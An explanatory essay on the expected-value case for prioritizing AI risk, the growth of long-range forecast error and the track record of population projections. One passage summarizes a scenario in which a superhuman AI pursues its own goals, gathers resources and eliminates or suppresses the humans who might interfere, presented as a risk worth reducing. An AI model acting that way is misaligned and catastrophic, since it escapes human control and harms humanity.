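# Century-long projections and the case for prioritizing AI

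## Where century-long projections enter the case for putting AI first

Cause prioritization compares problems such as malaria, climate change and the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to find where extra money or work would do the most good. One influential argument puts AI at or near the top because advanced AI might cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. If humanity avoids that catastrophe, an enormous number of people may live in the centuries and millennia that follow. So even a very small reduction in the probability of the catastrophe could do more good, on average, than the best ordinary charity.

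The argument for prioritizing AI rests on projections of how many people could live in the future, and on projections about technology, economic growth and risk. Many of these reach a century ahead or much further, and the strength of the argument depends partly on how reliable they are.

### The basic terms

A projection is an estimate of what a quantity will be if stated assumptions hold. A forecast is a projection that its author expects to come true. In 2019, for example, the United Nations projected that world population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100, given certain assumptions about births and deaths. Someone who plans on that number is using it as a forecast. A projection's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it refers to, in this case 81.

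Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3, although no ticket pays out £3. Expected population is calculated the same way. If there is a 10 percent chance that 1,000 people will live somewhere and a 90 percent chance that nobody will, the expected population is 100.

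An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney define the second kind slightly differently, as any irreversible outcome about as bad as extinction. A collapse of civilization without recovery or a permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify, but a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not if humanity later recovered.

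Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main consideration, or the main one, in what we should do now. Ordinary long-range planning looks ahead a few decades or perhaps a century (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*), whereas longtermists also weigh effects thousands or millions of years away. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends a stronger version, on which the far future matters most, and defines the far future as starting roughly 100 years after the decision.

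### The formula

Suppose that the probability of an existential catastrophe is p. Suppose also that the future has value V if humanity avoids the catastrophe, and no value if it does not. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p) × V. An action that lowers p by a small amount d raises this to (1 − p + d) × V. The difference between the two is d × V, or in words:

**expected gain = (reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (expected value of the future that survival makes possible)**

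The starting risk p has dropped out, so lowering the risk from 20 percent to 19 percent gains exactly as much as lowering it from 2 percent to 1 percent. In practice p still matters, because d cannot exceed p and authors usually estimate d by guessing what share of p some effort would remove.

V is usually expressed as a number of lives. This assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out these moral assumptions in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

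Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. He then considers cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one part in 10^8. The expected gain is 10^16 ÷ 10^8 = 10^8, or 100 million lives.

The same risk reduction is worth much less if the future is shorter. Greaves and colleagues mention a modest case in which ten billion people are born in each of the next ten centuries and none after that, which gives 10^11 future lives. In that case, the risk reduction is worth 1,000 lives, 100,000 times fewer than before, although the danger and the remedy are the same.

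Whether 1,000 expected lives is a good return depends on the price. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. At that rate, saving 1,000 lives would cost $4 million and saving 100 million would cost $400 billion. A project that achieved Bostrom's tiny risk reduction for $1 billion would therefore be far more cost-effective than bednets over the long future, but far less so over the short one.

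### How many lives are at stake

The estimates of V differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how far humanity might spread and whether future minds might run on computers.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has about 10^13 stars and each could support 10^10 biological humans, 10^23 people could be alive at once. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about 10^38 lives per century. The paper concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though every year of delay wastes so many potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

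Bostrom's 2013 paper adds estimates for the whole accessible universe: at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length if minds run on computers. He gives the 10^52 figure a 1 percent chance of being correct and calculates that reducing the risk by one part in 10^20 would gain 10^20 lives. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation in an online post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, started with 10^50 expected lives and a reduction of 10^-20, which multiply to 10^30. Bostrom's printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, a slip that is easy to miss with exponents this large. His conclusion would be the same with either number.

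The 10^16 in the worked example is a count of possible lives, not a probability-weighted average. Bostrom considers it a conservative lower bound because it leaves out space settlement and computer minds. Greaves and colleagues weight by probability, assigning a 0.1 percent chance to humanity lasting the full billion years on Earth with ten billion people per century, and arrive at 10^14 expected lives.

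Greaves and MacAskill offer three estimates of the expected number of future lives and invite readers to substitute their own. Their "restricted" estimate of 10^14 assumes that humanity lasts a million years on Earth, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. Their main estimate of 10^24 allows for space settlement. They regard it as low, because even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10^32 expected lives. They take their scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which puts the expected number at around 10^30, most of it from digital minds spread across many star systems. For comparison, about 10^11 people have lived so far.

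| Source | What the estimate assumes | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and colleagues | Ten more centuries, ten billion births in each | 10^11 |
| Greaves and colleagues | 0.1% chance of a billion years on Earth | 10^14 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | A million years on Earth, nothing beyond | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 2013 | A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System | 10^18 |
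| Greaves and MacAskill, main | Some chance of wide space settlement or digital minds | 10^24 |
| Newberry | Probability-weighted, mostly digital minds in space | 10^30 |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Computer minds throughout the accessible universe | 10^52 |

### What the authors say about AI

Bostrom barely mentions AI as a danger in his 2003 paper. He brings up a possible "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological advance, mainly as a reason why people now alive might live to enjoy the long future. By 2013 he listed machine intelligence, advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology among the likely sources of existential risk in the decades ahead. He gave no separate figure for AI, but he reported that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent. He added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

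Greaves and MacAskill apply the full formula to AI. They describe two ways AI could set the course of the far future. In one, a system far more capable than people pursues its own goals, gathers resources, and eliminates or permanently suppresses the humans who might interfere. In the other, an authoritarian state builds such a system first and uses it to make its rule permanent. Either outcome might leave a large population, in which case the loss is the difference in value between a good populated future and a bad one.

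They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, which they consider very conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives an absolute risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, so each $100 buys a reduction of 1 in 10^12. They then multiply that by the number of future lives. They do similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

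| $100 spent on | Lives gained if the future holds 10^24 | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The size of the future determines whether reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and asteroids does more good per dollar than buying bednets. It doesn't change how the three risks rank, because a larger future multiplies the value of reducing each one by the same factor. AI ranks first because of how likely the catastrophe is and how much a dollar reduces that likelihood. With the smallest future considered, only AI work still does more good per dollar than bednets.

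The AI probabilities also have the weakest support of any numbers in the table. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and rely on expert judgment instead. Part of AI's lead over pandemics comes from their choice of projects. The pandemic estimate is for a $250 billion program to strengthen health systems in general, while the AI estimate is for money spent carefully on the risk from AI specifically.

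The philosopher Toby Ord focuses more on the risks themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), he notes that Earth's remaining billion habitable years leave time for trillions of human lives, and he puts total existential risk over the century at about one in six. He broke this down in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*: one in ten from AI that does not share human goals, one in 30 from pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. AI alone accounts for more than half of the total. His figure for AI is also 100 times the one Greaves and MacAskill use, which makes the expected gain 100 times larger too.

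### The projections inside the formula

The formula looks as though it needs two numbers. To arrive at them, an author has to project at least five things.

Future population is the most visible century-long projection in the case for putting AI first. Greaves and MacAskill begin with the United Nations figure for 2100. They then consider a much higher plateau, perhaps a trillion people, and the possibility that population will shrink for a long time because richer societies have fewer children.

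The role of economic growth is less obvious. A trillion people, or settlements around other stars, would require technology and wealth well beyond today's. All the estimates above 10^16 in the first table depend on growth continuing for a long time, or at least on some chance that it does. Ord thinks the record of progress is long enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who says it is about to end.

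Another input is the arrival date of powerful AI. Work done today can lower the risk only if it still applies to the systems that people eventually build. The date also affects growth and the number of digital minds, so an error in it would spread to the other inputs.

The case for putting AI first requires projecting existential risk both for this century and for all the centuries after it. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would on average complete only five more, which means about 5 × 10^10 lives at ten billion per century. The larger estimates of V assume a much better outcome. Ord argues that the present level of risk can last no more than a few centuries, since humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. The hypothesis that risk is high now and will later become very low is called the time of perils, a phrase Ord takes from Carl Sagan.

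The last projection concerns persistence, or how long an action's effects last before other events erase them. Most actions leave no predictable trace after a few centuries. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and they think control of society by AI systems, which could copy themselves indefinitely, might be another.

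### Three horizons

These projections cover very different lengths of time. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive look years to decades ahead, and the people making them now can expect to see many of them tested. Most stated risk figures, like the United Nations population figure, cover the period to 2100 or the next 100 years, so few of the people who make them will live to check them.

Estimates of the size of the future cover thousands of years or more, and nobody makes them by extrapolating current trends. Greaves and MacAskill draw on the age of our species, which implies at least 87,000 more years if natural causes were the only threat, and on the lifespans of other mammal species, which average somewhere between half a million and six million years. The billion-year limit, which comes from astronomy, is a reasonably secure estimate of how long the planet could support people, but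 it has no bearing on whether people will survive that long.

Some arguments for working on AI use only the shorter horizons and count just the harm that a catastrophe would do to people already alive.

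## How forecast error grows with the length of the forecast

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. For simple kinds of series, statisticians can work out how fast, and the answer depends mainly on whether the effect of a surprise fades, lasts, or changes the rate of growth itself.

### A steady trend with lasting shocks

A standard model for a growing quantity such as national income is the random walk with drift. Each year the series changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus an unpredictable shock. Economists usually apply the model to the natural logarithm of the quantity, because a constant step in the logarithm means constant percentage growth, with a step of 0.03 being a rise of about 3 percent.

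Shocks in this model never wear off. If a war cuts national income by 5 percent, income in every later year is 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. After h years, the logarithm of income has therefore risen by h times the drift plus the sum of h separate shocks.

A forecaster has to estimate the drift. With T years of data, the obvious estimate is the average annual change over those years. The forecast for h years ahead is then the latest value plus h times the estimated drift. Future shocks and error in the estimated drift can both make the forecast wrong. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, work out how much each contributes to the error.

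Let s be the standard deviation of the annual shocks, a measure of their typical size, so that each shock has variance s². If the shocks are independent, meaning that one year's shock does not help predict the next, their variances add. The h shocks between the forecast and its target date therefore contribute a total variance of h × s².

Past shocks cause the error in the trend. They distorted the data, so the estimated drift differs from the true one by the average of T past shocks, which has a variance of s²/T. The forecaster repeats this mistake in each of the h years. That multiplies the error by h and its variance by h², which makes the contribution h² × s²/T. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total is:

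**error variance = s² × (h + h²/T)**

The standard error is the square root of the error variance and measures the typical size of a forecast error. The table gives standard errors in logarithms for shocks of 3 percent a year and 100 years of data.

| Horizon (years) | From future shocks alone | From the misjudged trend alone | Both together | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
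| 50 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 23 |

If the shocks are normally distributed, the outcome has about a two-thirds chance of landing within one standard error of the forecast. For a forecast of 100 a century ahead, that range is about 65 to 153, which is still useful for many purposes. For a forecast of 100 a millennium ahead, it is about 4 to 2,300, and a range with a 95 percent chance of containing the outcome would extend by a factor of nearly 500 in each direction. Extrapolating a trend that far is almost uninformative, so estimates of humanity's long-run population need some other basis, such as the species lifespans that Greaves and MacAskill use.

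Error in the estimated trend adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do once the forecast period is longer than the data record. More data reduces only the trend error. The standard error of a 100-year forecast would be 0.67 with 25 years of data instead of 100, and 0.30 with unlimited data. Further study of the past could not reduce it below 0.30, because the remaining error comes from shocks that have not happened yet.

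Many published ranges leave out the trend error. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that this error makes the forecast variance grow with the square of the horizon. But the US Congressional Budget Office held its estimated parameters fixed when it simulated economic growth over 75 years. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, point out that this understates the uncertainty. Another simplification in the office's model overstated it by a similar amount, so the published range was about right.

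The formula also assumes independent shocks. If good years tend to follow good years, errors build up faster. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts against historical data for 53 technologies. They found that squared errors grew roughly in proportion to h + h²/T, but were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

Some forecasters extrapolate from a variable other than time. An experience curve, for example, relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the corresponding error formula, in which the trend error depends on how much production will grow relative to its growth in the past data. If production keeps growing at a steady rate, the result is again h + h²/T. If production speeds up, the error is larger because the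 forecaster is extrapolating further beyond the past data.

### Average growth is easier to forecast than the final level

The error in the average annual growth rate is the forecast error divided by h, and its variance is s² × (1/h + 1/T). This variance shrinks as the horizon lengthens because good and bad years cancel out. In the worked example, the standard error of average growth is 1.0 percentage point over 10 years, 0.4 over a century and 0.3 over a millennium.

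A forecast of average growth can therefore look more precise the further ahead it reaches, even as the level it implies becomes less accurate. An error of only 0.3 percentage points a year compounds over 1,000 years to the factor of 23 in the table.

### Surprises that fade

Other series drift back toward a fixed average after a shock. Suppose a series keeps 90 percent of its distance from the average each year. After ten years, a shock has shrunk to 35 percent of its original size. The variances of all past shocks, each shrunk according to its age, add up to at most s²/(1 − 0.9²), where s is the standard deviation of the annual shocks. If s is 3 percent, the standard error levels off at about 7 percent, however long the forecast.

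A long-range forecast of a series that tends to return to its average contains little more than that average, because the series' current value soon stops mattering. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) describes a test by Breitung and Knüppel (2018), who concluded that economic forecasts become uninformative beyond several quarters.

A growing series can behave similarly if it returns to a fixed trend line. If the forecaster knows the line, the error stays bounded. If the forecaster must estimate its slope, Clements and Hendry find that the variance again grows with the square of the horizon, but starts much smaller. With 100 years of data and typical departures from the line of 3 percent, the standard error is 0.03 at a horizon of 100 years and 0.11 at 1,000 years. The typical error at 1,000 years is a factor of 1.1, compared with 23 for the random walk.

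The size of the forecast error depends heavily on which model is right, and the two can be hard to tell apart in real data. Clements and Hendry simulated the effect of choosing the wrong one by fitting a straight line to 100 periods of random-walk data, with growth of 2.5 percent a period and shocks of 5 percent. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.51 points across simulations, about twelve times as much. A forecaster who trusted the formula would expect a trend error of about 4 percent after another 100 periods, but the actual error would be about 50 percent.

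### A growth rate that wanders

In both models so far, the underlying growth rate is constant. But it may instead follow a random walk, moving a little each year with no tendency to return to any particular value.

In an h-year forecast, a change in growth in the first year affects all h years, so it shifts the final level by h times its own size. A change in the second year affects h − 1 years, and so on down to the last year's change, which counts once. If q is the standard deviation of the annual changes in growth, the variance of the final level is q² × (h² + (h − 1)² + … + 1), which is close to q² × h³/3 for long horizons.

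If the growth rate typically moves by 0.1 percentage points a year, the movement adds only 0.02 to the standard error after 10 years, which would be easy to miss in the data. The next table compares the models for longer forecasts.

| Standard error in logarithms | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a known average | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Returns to an estimated trend line | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
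| Random walk with drift | 0.10 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| Wandering growth rate alone | 0.02 | 0.58 | 18 |

A standard error of 18 in natural logarithms is a factor of tens of millions. Physical limits would keep the outcomes for any real population or economy from varying that widely, but the figure shows how little can be inferred about the distant future from a current growth rate if growth can drift without limit.

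Real forecasts can contain several of these errors at once. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of world population forecasting, models the errors in past United Nations forecasts as a mixture of three parts. The part corresponding to yearly shocks has a variance that grows with the horizon, the part corresponding to a misjudged starting growth rate has one that grows with the horizon squared, and the part corresponding to a wandering growth rate has one that grows with the horizon cubed.

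Müller and Watson find that US population growth behaves much like a random walk, while growth in US income per head fluctuates around a fairly stable average. They give ranges with a stated 90 percent chance of containing average annual growth. As the forecast lengthens from 10 to 75 years, the range for income per head narrows from 0.3–3.7 percent to 0.9–2.7 percent, while the range for population widens from 0.4–1.2 percent to 0.0–1.6 percent.

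### Structural breaks

These formulas all assume that the process that produced the past data will also produce the future data. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, and no formula based on past data can cover every possible break. Clements and Hendry think breaks are probably one of the main reasons economic forecasts fail.

Forecasters can allow for breaks of a familiar kind. Müller and Watson simulated data with sudden shifts in average level and volatility, like those in the postwar US economy. Their most cautious 90 percent ranges still contained the outcome between 79 and 95 percent of the time. But they had to assume how often breaks happen and how large they are, and they acknowledge that any method can fail if a future break is large enough.

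They also imagine a forecaster in 1946 using data from 1901 onward to predict growth in US income per head. The standard deviation of annual growth in those years was 7.8 percent, so the forecaster would have given a two-thirds chance to average growth of between 0.1 and 3.7 percent over the next 46 years. Actual growth averaged 2.1 percent, well inside that range. But growth varied much less after the war, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percent, and a forecaster who had known this could have narrowed the range to 1.3–2.4 percent.

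A range based on a calm period can be too narrow. For the US population, the National Research Council used forecast errors from 1970 onward and put the top of the 95 percent range 15 percent above the central forecast after 50 years. An earlier study by Lee and Tuljapurkar used data from the whole 20th century and put it 37 percent above the central forecast.

Powerful AI could cause a structural break in economic growth. Past growth rates come from economies without it, so they can't show how large the break would be. They are equally weak evidence for a confident forecast that growth will continue as before and for any particular estimate of how much AI would speed it up.

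### Intervals, coverage and bias

A forecast interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The usual method takes the central forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, about 2 for a 95 percent interval (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If a forecaster issues many 90 percent intervals and only 60 percent of outcomes fall inside them, the intervals are too narrow.

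Chatfield concludes that forecast intervals tend to be too narrow. Forecasters choose the model that best fits the past, then calculate the interval as though that model were known to be correct. Uncertainty about the model's parameters is often a smaller problem, but it can matter when there are fewer than about 50 observations, especially at long horizons.

Müller and Watson show how much the choice of model can matter. They used 260 days of interest rates on US Treasury bills to forecast the average rate over the next 130 days, and repeated this from 1954 to 2014. When they assumed that rates fluctuate around a stable average, their 90 percent intervals contained the outcome only 24 percent of the time. Allowing for longer-lasting movements raised that share to 73 percent, and widening the intervals to guard against the least favourable cases raised it to 85 percent.

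Bias is the average signed error. If half of a set of forecasts are 10 percent too high and half are 10 percent too low, the bias is zero although every forecast is wrong. The standard interval assumes no bias because it puts the central forecast in the middle. A forecaster who consistently overestimates growth will therefore produce intervals that are centered too high. Detecting this bias requires comparing forecasts with actual outcomes, because the error-growth formula does not measure it.

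### Why long forecasts are hard to test

Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes are scarce at long horizons. If a data series covers 150 years and a forecaster needs the first 48 to estimate the trend, the remaining 102 years are enough to test two 50-year forecasts over separate periods, or one 100-year forecast.

Starting a new forecast every year produces more results but not much more information. The same series would yield 53 forecasts of 50 years, but any two made in consecutive years share 49 years of outcomes. One depression or baby boom would affect nearly all 53 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with their technology forecasts. To judge how much of the error could be luck, they simulated thousands of data sets of the same size and repeated their analysis on each.

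Two independent tests can't establish whether a 90 percent interval is reliable. Both outcomes would fall inside the interval 81 percent of the time if its true coverage were 90 percent, and a quarter of the time if its true coverage were only 50 percent. Measuring coverage with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 36 independent tests. For 50-year forecasts, that means 1,800 years of data after the fitting period.

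Müller and Watson used daily financial data because economic records allow so few long-run tests. Although their forecasts reached only six months ahead, that was half the length of the sample they were based on. This tests the statistical method well, but it cannot show whether an economy will go through changes over a century that never occur within six months.

Another option is to pool many countries and treat each as a separate test. But wars, recessions and changes in family size often cross borders, so forecasts for different countries tend to go wrong together. The National Research Council found an average correlation of 0.15 between the errors of countries in the same region, and 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Twenty countries provide about as much evidence on the average error as five independent ones if the correlation is 0.15, and about as much as two if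 it is 0.50.

According to the National Research Council, a correlation of just 0.1 between the forecast errors of different regions would make the uncertainty about world population 25 to 30 percent larger. The council could not distinguish a correlation that small from zero in its data.

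## Population projections and their errors, from five years to three centuries

Demographers have published population projections for most of the world's countries since the 1950s. Many of the target dates have passed, so researchers can check projections made up to about 40 years ahead against what happened. These projections were accurate for the world as a whole and less accurate for single countries. There is no such record for longer projections, and published figures for 2300 range from about 1 billion to 26 billion people.

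### Following people as they age

A forecaster could fit a curve to past population totals and extend it. The "doomsday" equation of 1960 was a curve of this kind, and it had the world's population becoming infinite in 2026. Demographers nearly always use the cohort-component method instead. A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time, and the method follows each one as it ages, usually in steps of five years:

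1. Start with the number of people of each sex in each five-year age group, such as women aged 20 to 24.
2. Multiply each group by the share of its members likely to survive the next five years. The survivors move up one age group.
3. Multiply the number of women in each age group from 15 to 49 by the expected birth rate at that age. Add up the births, divide them into boys and girls, and subtract the children likely to die before the five years are over.
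4. Add the people expected to move into the country, and subtract those expected to leave.

The result is the population five years later, again by age and sex, and the forecaster repeats the steps from there.

Demographers have to forecast the rates of survival, birth and migration, and the rest of the projection is arithmetic. They summarize birth rates with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant in the long run. This replacement rate is a little above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. It is higher where many children die young.

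### The first generation and after

An invented country shows why the method works for about a generation. It has 40 million people under 30, 30 million aged 30 to 59, and 15 million aged 60 or over. Nobody migrates, and everyone has their children at 30. Everyone under 30 survives to the middle group, four in five of the middle group survive to the oldest, and nobody reaches 90. Each step covers 30 years to keep the arithmetic short.

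In the first step, the 40 million young people move into the middle group and 24 million people move from it into old age. The young also have 40 million children if the rate is 2.1 per woman, or about 29 million (40 × 1.5 ÷ 2.1) if it is 1.5.

| Children per woman | Now | After 30 years | 60 years | 90 years | 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 85 million | 104 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 1.75 | 85 million | 97 | 93 | 78 | 65 |
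| 1.5 | 85 million | 93 | 81 | 58 | 41 |

Suppose a forecaster expects 2.1 children per woman but women have 1.5. The projected population is only 12 percent too high after 30 years, because 64 million of the people alive then were already alive at the start. The error grows to 38 percent after 60 years and 94 percent after 90, because the children who were never born have no children of their own.

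The population also grows for the first 30 years in every row, even at 1.5 children per woman. A country with many young people has many future parents, so its population keeps rising for decades after fertility drops below replacement, an effect demographers call momentum. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), momentum accounts for 79 percent of projected world population growth through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people.

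Past projections contain the errors this reasoning predicts. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, compared past UN and World Bank projections with later estimates for its review *Beyond Six Billion*, and the comparison appears in *The Accuracy of Past Projections*. For people between about 15 and 64, projections for the major world regions were off by no more than 2 percent. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the number of children under five was 12 percent too high and the number of people over 80 was 12 percent too low. The demographer Nico Keilman had found the same pattern in projections by national statistical agencies in Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Forecasters expected more births than occurred and expected old people to die sooner than they did.

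### The world total in 2000

In 1958 the UN projected that 6.28 billion people would be alive in 2000. In 1998 it put the figure at 6.06 billion, so the 1958 projection was 3.6 percent too high. Of the UN's other projections for 2000, the one made in 1996 was the closest, missing by 1 percent. The one made in 1968 missed by 7 percent, and the rest by no more than 4 percent.

These errors are small, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy than the number of projections suggests. All the projections were for the same year, so a single surprise could make them all wrong in the same direction. This happened when fertility in several countries fell faster during the 1990s than earlier trends had suggested, and every projection came out too high.

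The UN has since raised its estimate of the "actual" 2000 population by roughly 100 million, which would cut the error of the 1958 projection to about 2 percent. Such revisions are normal. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN revised its estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times, thirteen of them upward.

### Errors for single countries

Country populations are harder to project than the world's. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* examines nine sets of projections from the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau, most of which cover between 110 and 180 countries. The percentage error is the projected population minus the actual one, divided by the actual one. In the table, the mean absolute error measures the size of the errors regardless of direction, while the bias includes their sign.

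| Horizon (years) | Mean absolute error | Bias | Mean absolute error if the last five years' growth rate had simply continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | +0.3% | 0 |
| 5 | 4.8% | +0.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | +1.5% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 9.4% | +2.4% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 12.2% | +3.4% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 14.2% | +3.5% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 17.2% | +5.8% | 22.6% |

The last column shows how well simple extrapolations, which require no demographic knowledge, would have done. The comparison unfairly favors them, and they look better than the demographers' projections at short horizons, because they start from the correct population while the demographers had to start from the estimates available at the time. After allowing for this, the National Academies found that the professional projections had about a third less error over 20 years than constant growth rates, and about two-thirds less than assuming no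 population change.

The error at a horizon of zero is 3.3 percent because some starting figures are wrong. Some countries had not held a census for years. When Nigeria held one in 1991, estimates of its population fell by almost 30 percent. Wrong starting figures explain at least 60 percent of the variation in bias among five-year projections, but only about 10 percent among 30-year ones, because by then errors in the assumed birth, death and migration rates have become much larger.

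The mean absolute error grows by about 2.5 percentage points with every additional five years. If yearly shocks around a known trend were the only source of error, it would grow with the square root of the horizon, and a 30-year projection would be about 2.4 times as wrong as a five-year one. The measured ratio is 3.6, even though the starting error inflates the five-year figure, which lowers the ratio. A misjudged population growth rate produces this kind of nearly straight-line increase in error.

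Projections for some countries were also much worse than the average. Ten years out, projections for eight countries in ten were within 10 percent of the later estimate. Thirty years out, projections were more than 30 percent too high for one country in ten and more than 20 percent too low for another one in ten.

Forecasters did much better with large countries, to which they gave more attention. At 20 years the mean error was 19 percent for countries with fewer than a million people and 4 percent for those with more than 100 million. The largest countries hold about 60 percent of humanity, so the small errors in their projections explain much of the accuracy of the world totals. The rest comes from errors in opposite directions offsetting each other. At 30 years the projection for a typical country was off by 17 percent, but the average of the signed errors was only 6 percent.

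Projections have not improved much. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found that the UN's forecasts of the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s. But the National Academies found little similar progress after 1970. Newer projections were more accurate mainly because they covered fewer years. Keilman found in 2008 that official forecasts in Europe had become no more accurate over 25 years.

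### Births, deaths and migration

Fertility explains three to four times as much of the error in country projections as mortality does. For industrial countries, projected fertility was on average 1.5 percent too high five years out and 4.5 percent too high 20 years out. Projections for most developing regions were also too high.

Forecasters underestimated life expectancy almost everywhere, which lowered their projections of total population and offset part of the error from fertility. The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where HIV/AIDS, weak health systems and slow economic growth left life expectancy almost five years below the 20-year projections.

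For a single country, migration matters at least as much as fertility. Forecasters correctly predicted even the direction of net migration in only 60 percent of cases. Most of these mistakes had little effect on the projections because net migration is usually small, but a few were enormous. For example, forecasters did not foresee how many workers would move to the oil-rich Gulf states. Migration errors are a large part of why 25-year projections for the Middle East and North Africa were off by almost 25 percent on average. The problem disappears for the world as a whole because every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another.

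Wars and social collapse also caused large errors. About two dozen countries, including Liberia, Lebanon and Kuwait, had a sudden change in their growth rate between 1970 and 2000, and projections for them had two to three times the usual absolute error. But there were few such countries, and leaving them out lowers the overall average error by only one or two percentage points. Misjudged birth rates caused more of the overall error than these events did.

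### The forecasts that missed the baby boom

Population projections made since the 1950s have tended to be too high, but forecasts from the 1930s and 1940s were too low. Subtracting a few percent from the official projection to correct for the upward bias is therefore risky.

By the mid-1930s, the US total fertility rate had fallen for more than a century, to little more than two children per woman. Leading forecasters expected the US population to stop growing before the end of the century at well under 200 million, and many British forecasters expected Britain's population to fall. During the baby boom that followed, the US fertility rate climbed above 3.5 in the late 1950s. The US population passed 200 million in 1967 and reached 281 million in 2000.

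The forecasters had extrapolated the trend in their data, and the trend reversed. Part of the reversal came from timing, because many couples had put off marriage and children during the Depression. The total fertility rate is calculated from births in a single year, so it falls when women postpone having children and rises when they catch up, even if each woman ends up with the same number. But families also became larger. American women born around 1910 had a little over two children each over their lifetimes, and those born in the early 1930s had about three.

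### The projected total for 2100

The UN revises its population projections every two or three years. Its central projection for the end of the century has fallen since 2019, as Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) shows.

| UN revision | Peak of world population | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None before 2100 | About 10.9 billion |
| 2019 | None before 2100 | 10.9 billion |
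| 2022 | 10.4 billion in 2086 | About 10.4 billion |
| 2024 | 10.3 billion in 2084 | 10.2 billion |

The 2024 revision was still the latest on the website of the UN Population Division in October 2026.

The UN's projection of world population in 2100 has dropped by only 6 percent, or about 700 million people, since 2013. Over the same period, its estimate of the chance that the population will stop growing this century rose from 30 percent to 80 percent. The odds went from 7 to 3 against to 4 to 1 in favor, so if the 2013 probability was sound, the evidence from those eleven years must have been about nine times as likely in a world that peaks this century as in one that does not. Alternatively, the 2013 estimate may have been too confident about continued growth. The UN names lower-than-expected fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China, as one of the main reasons it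 now expects an earlier peak.

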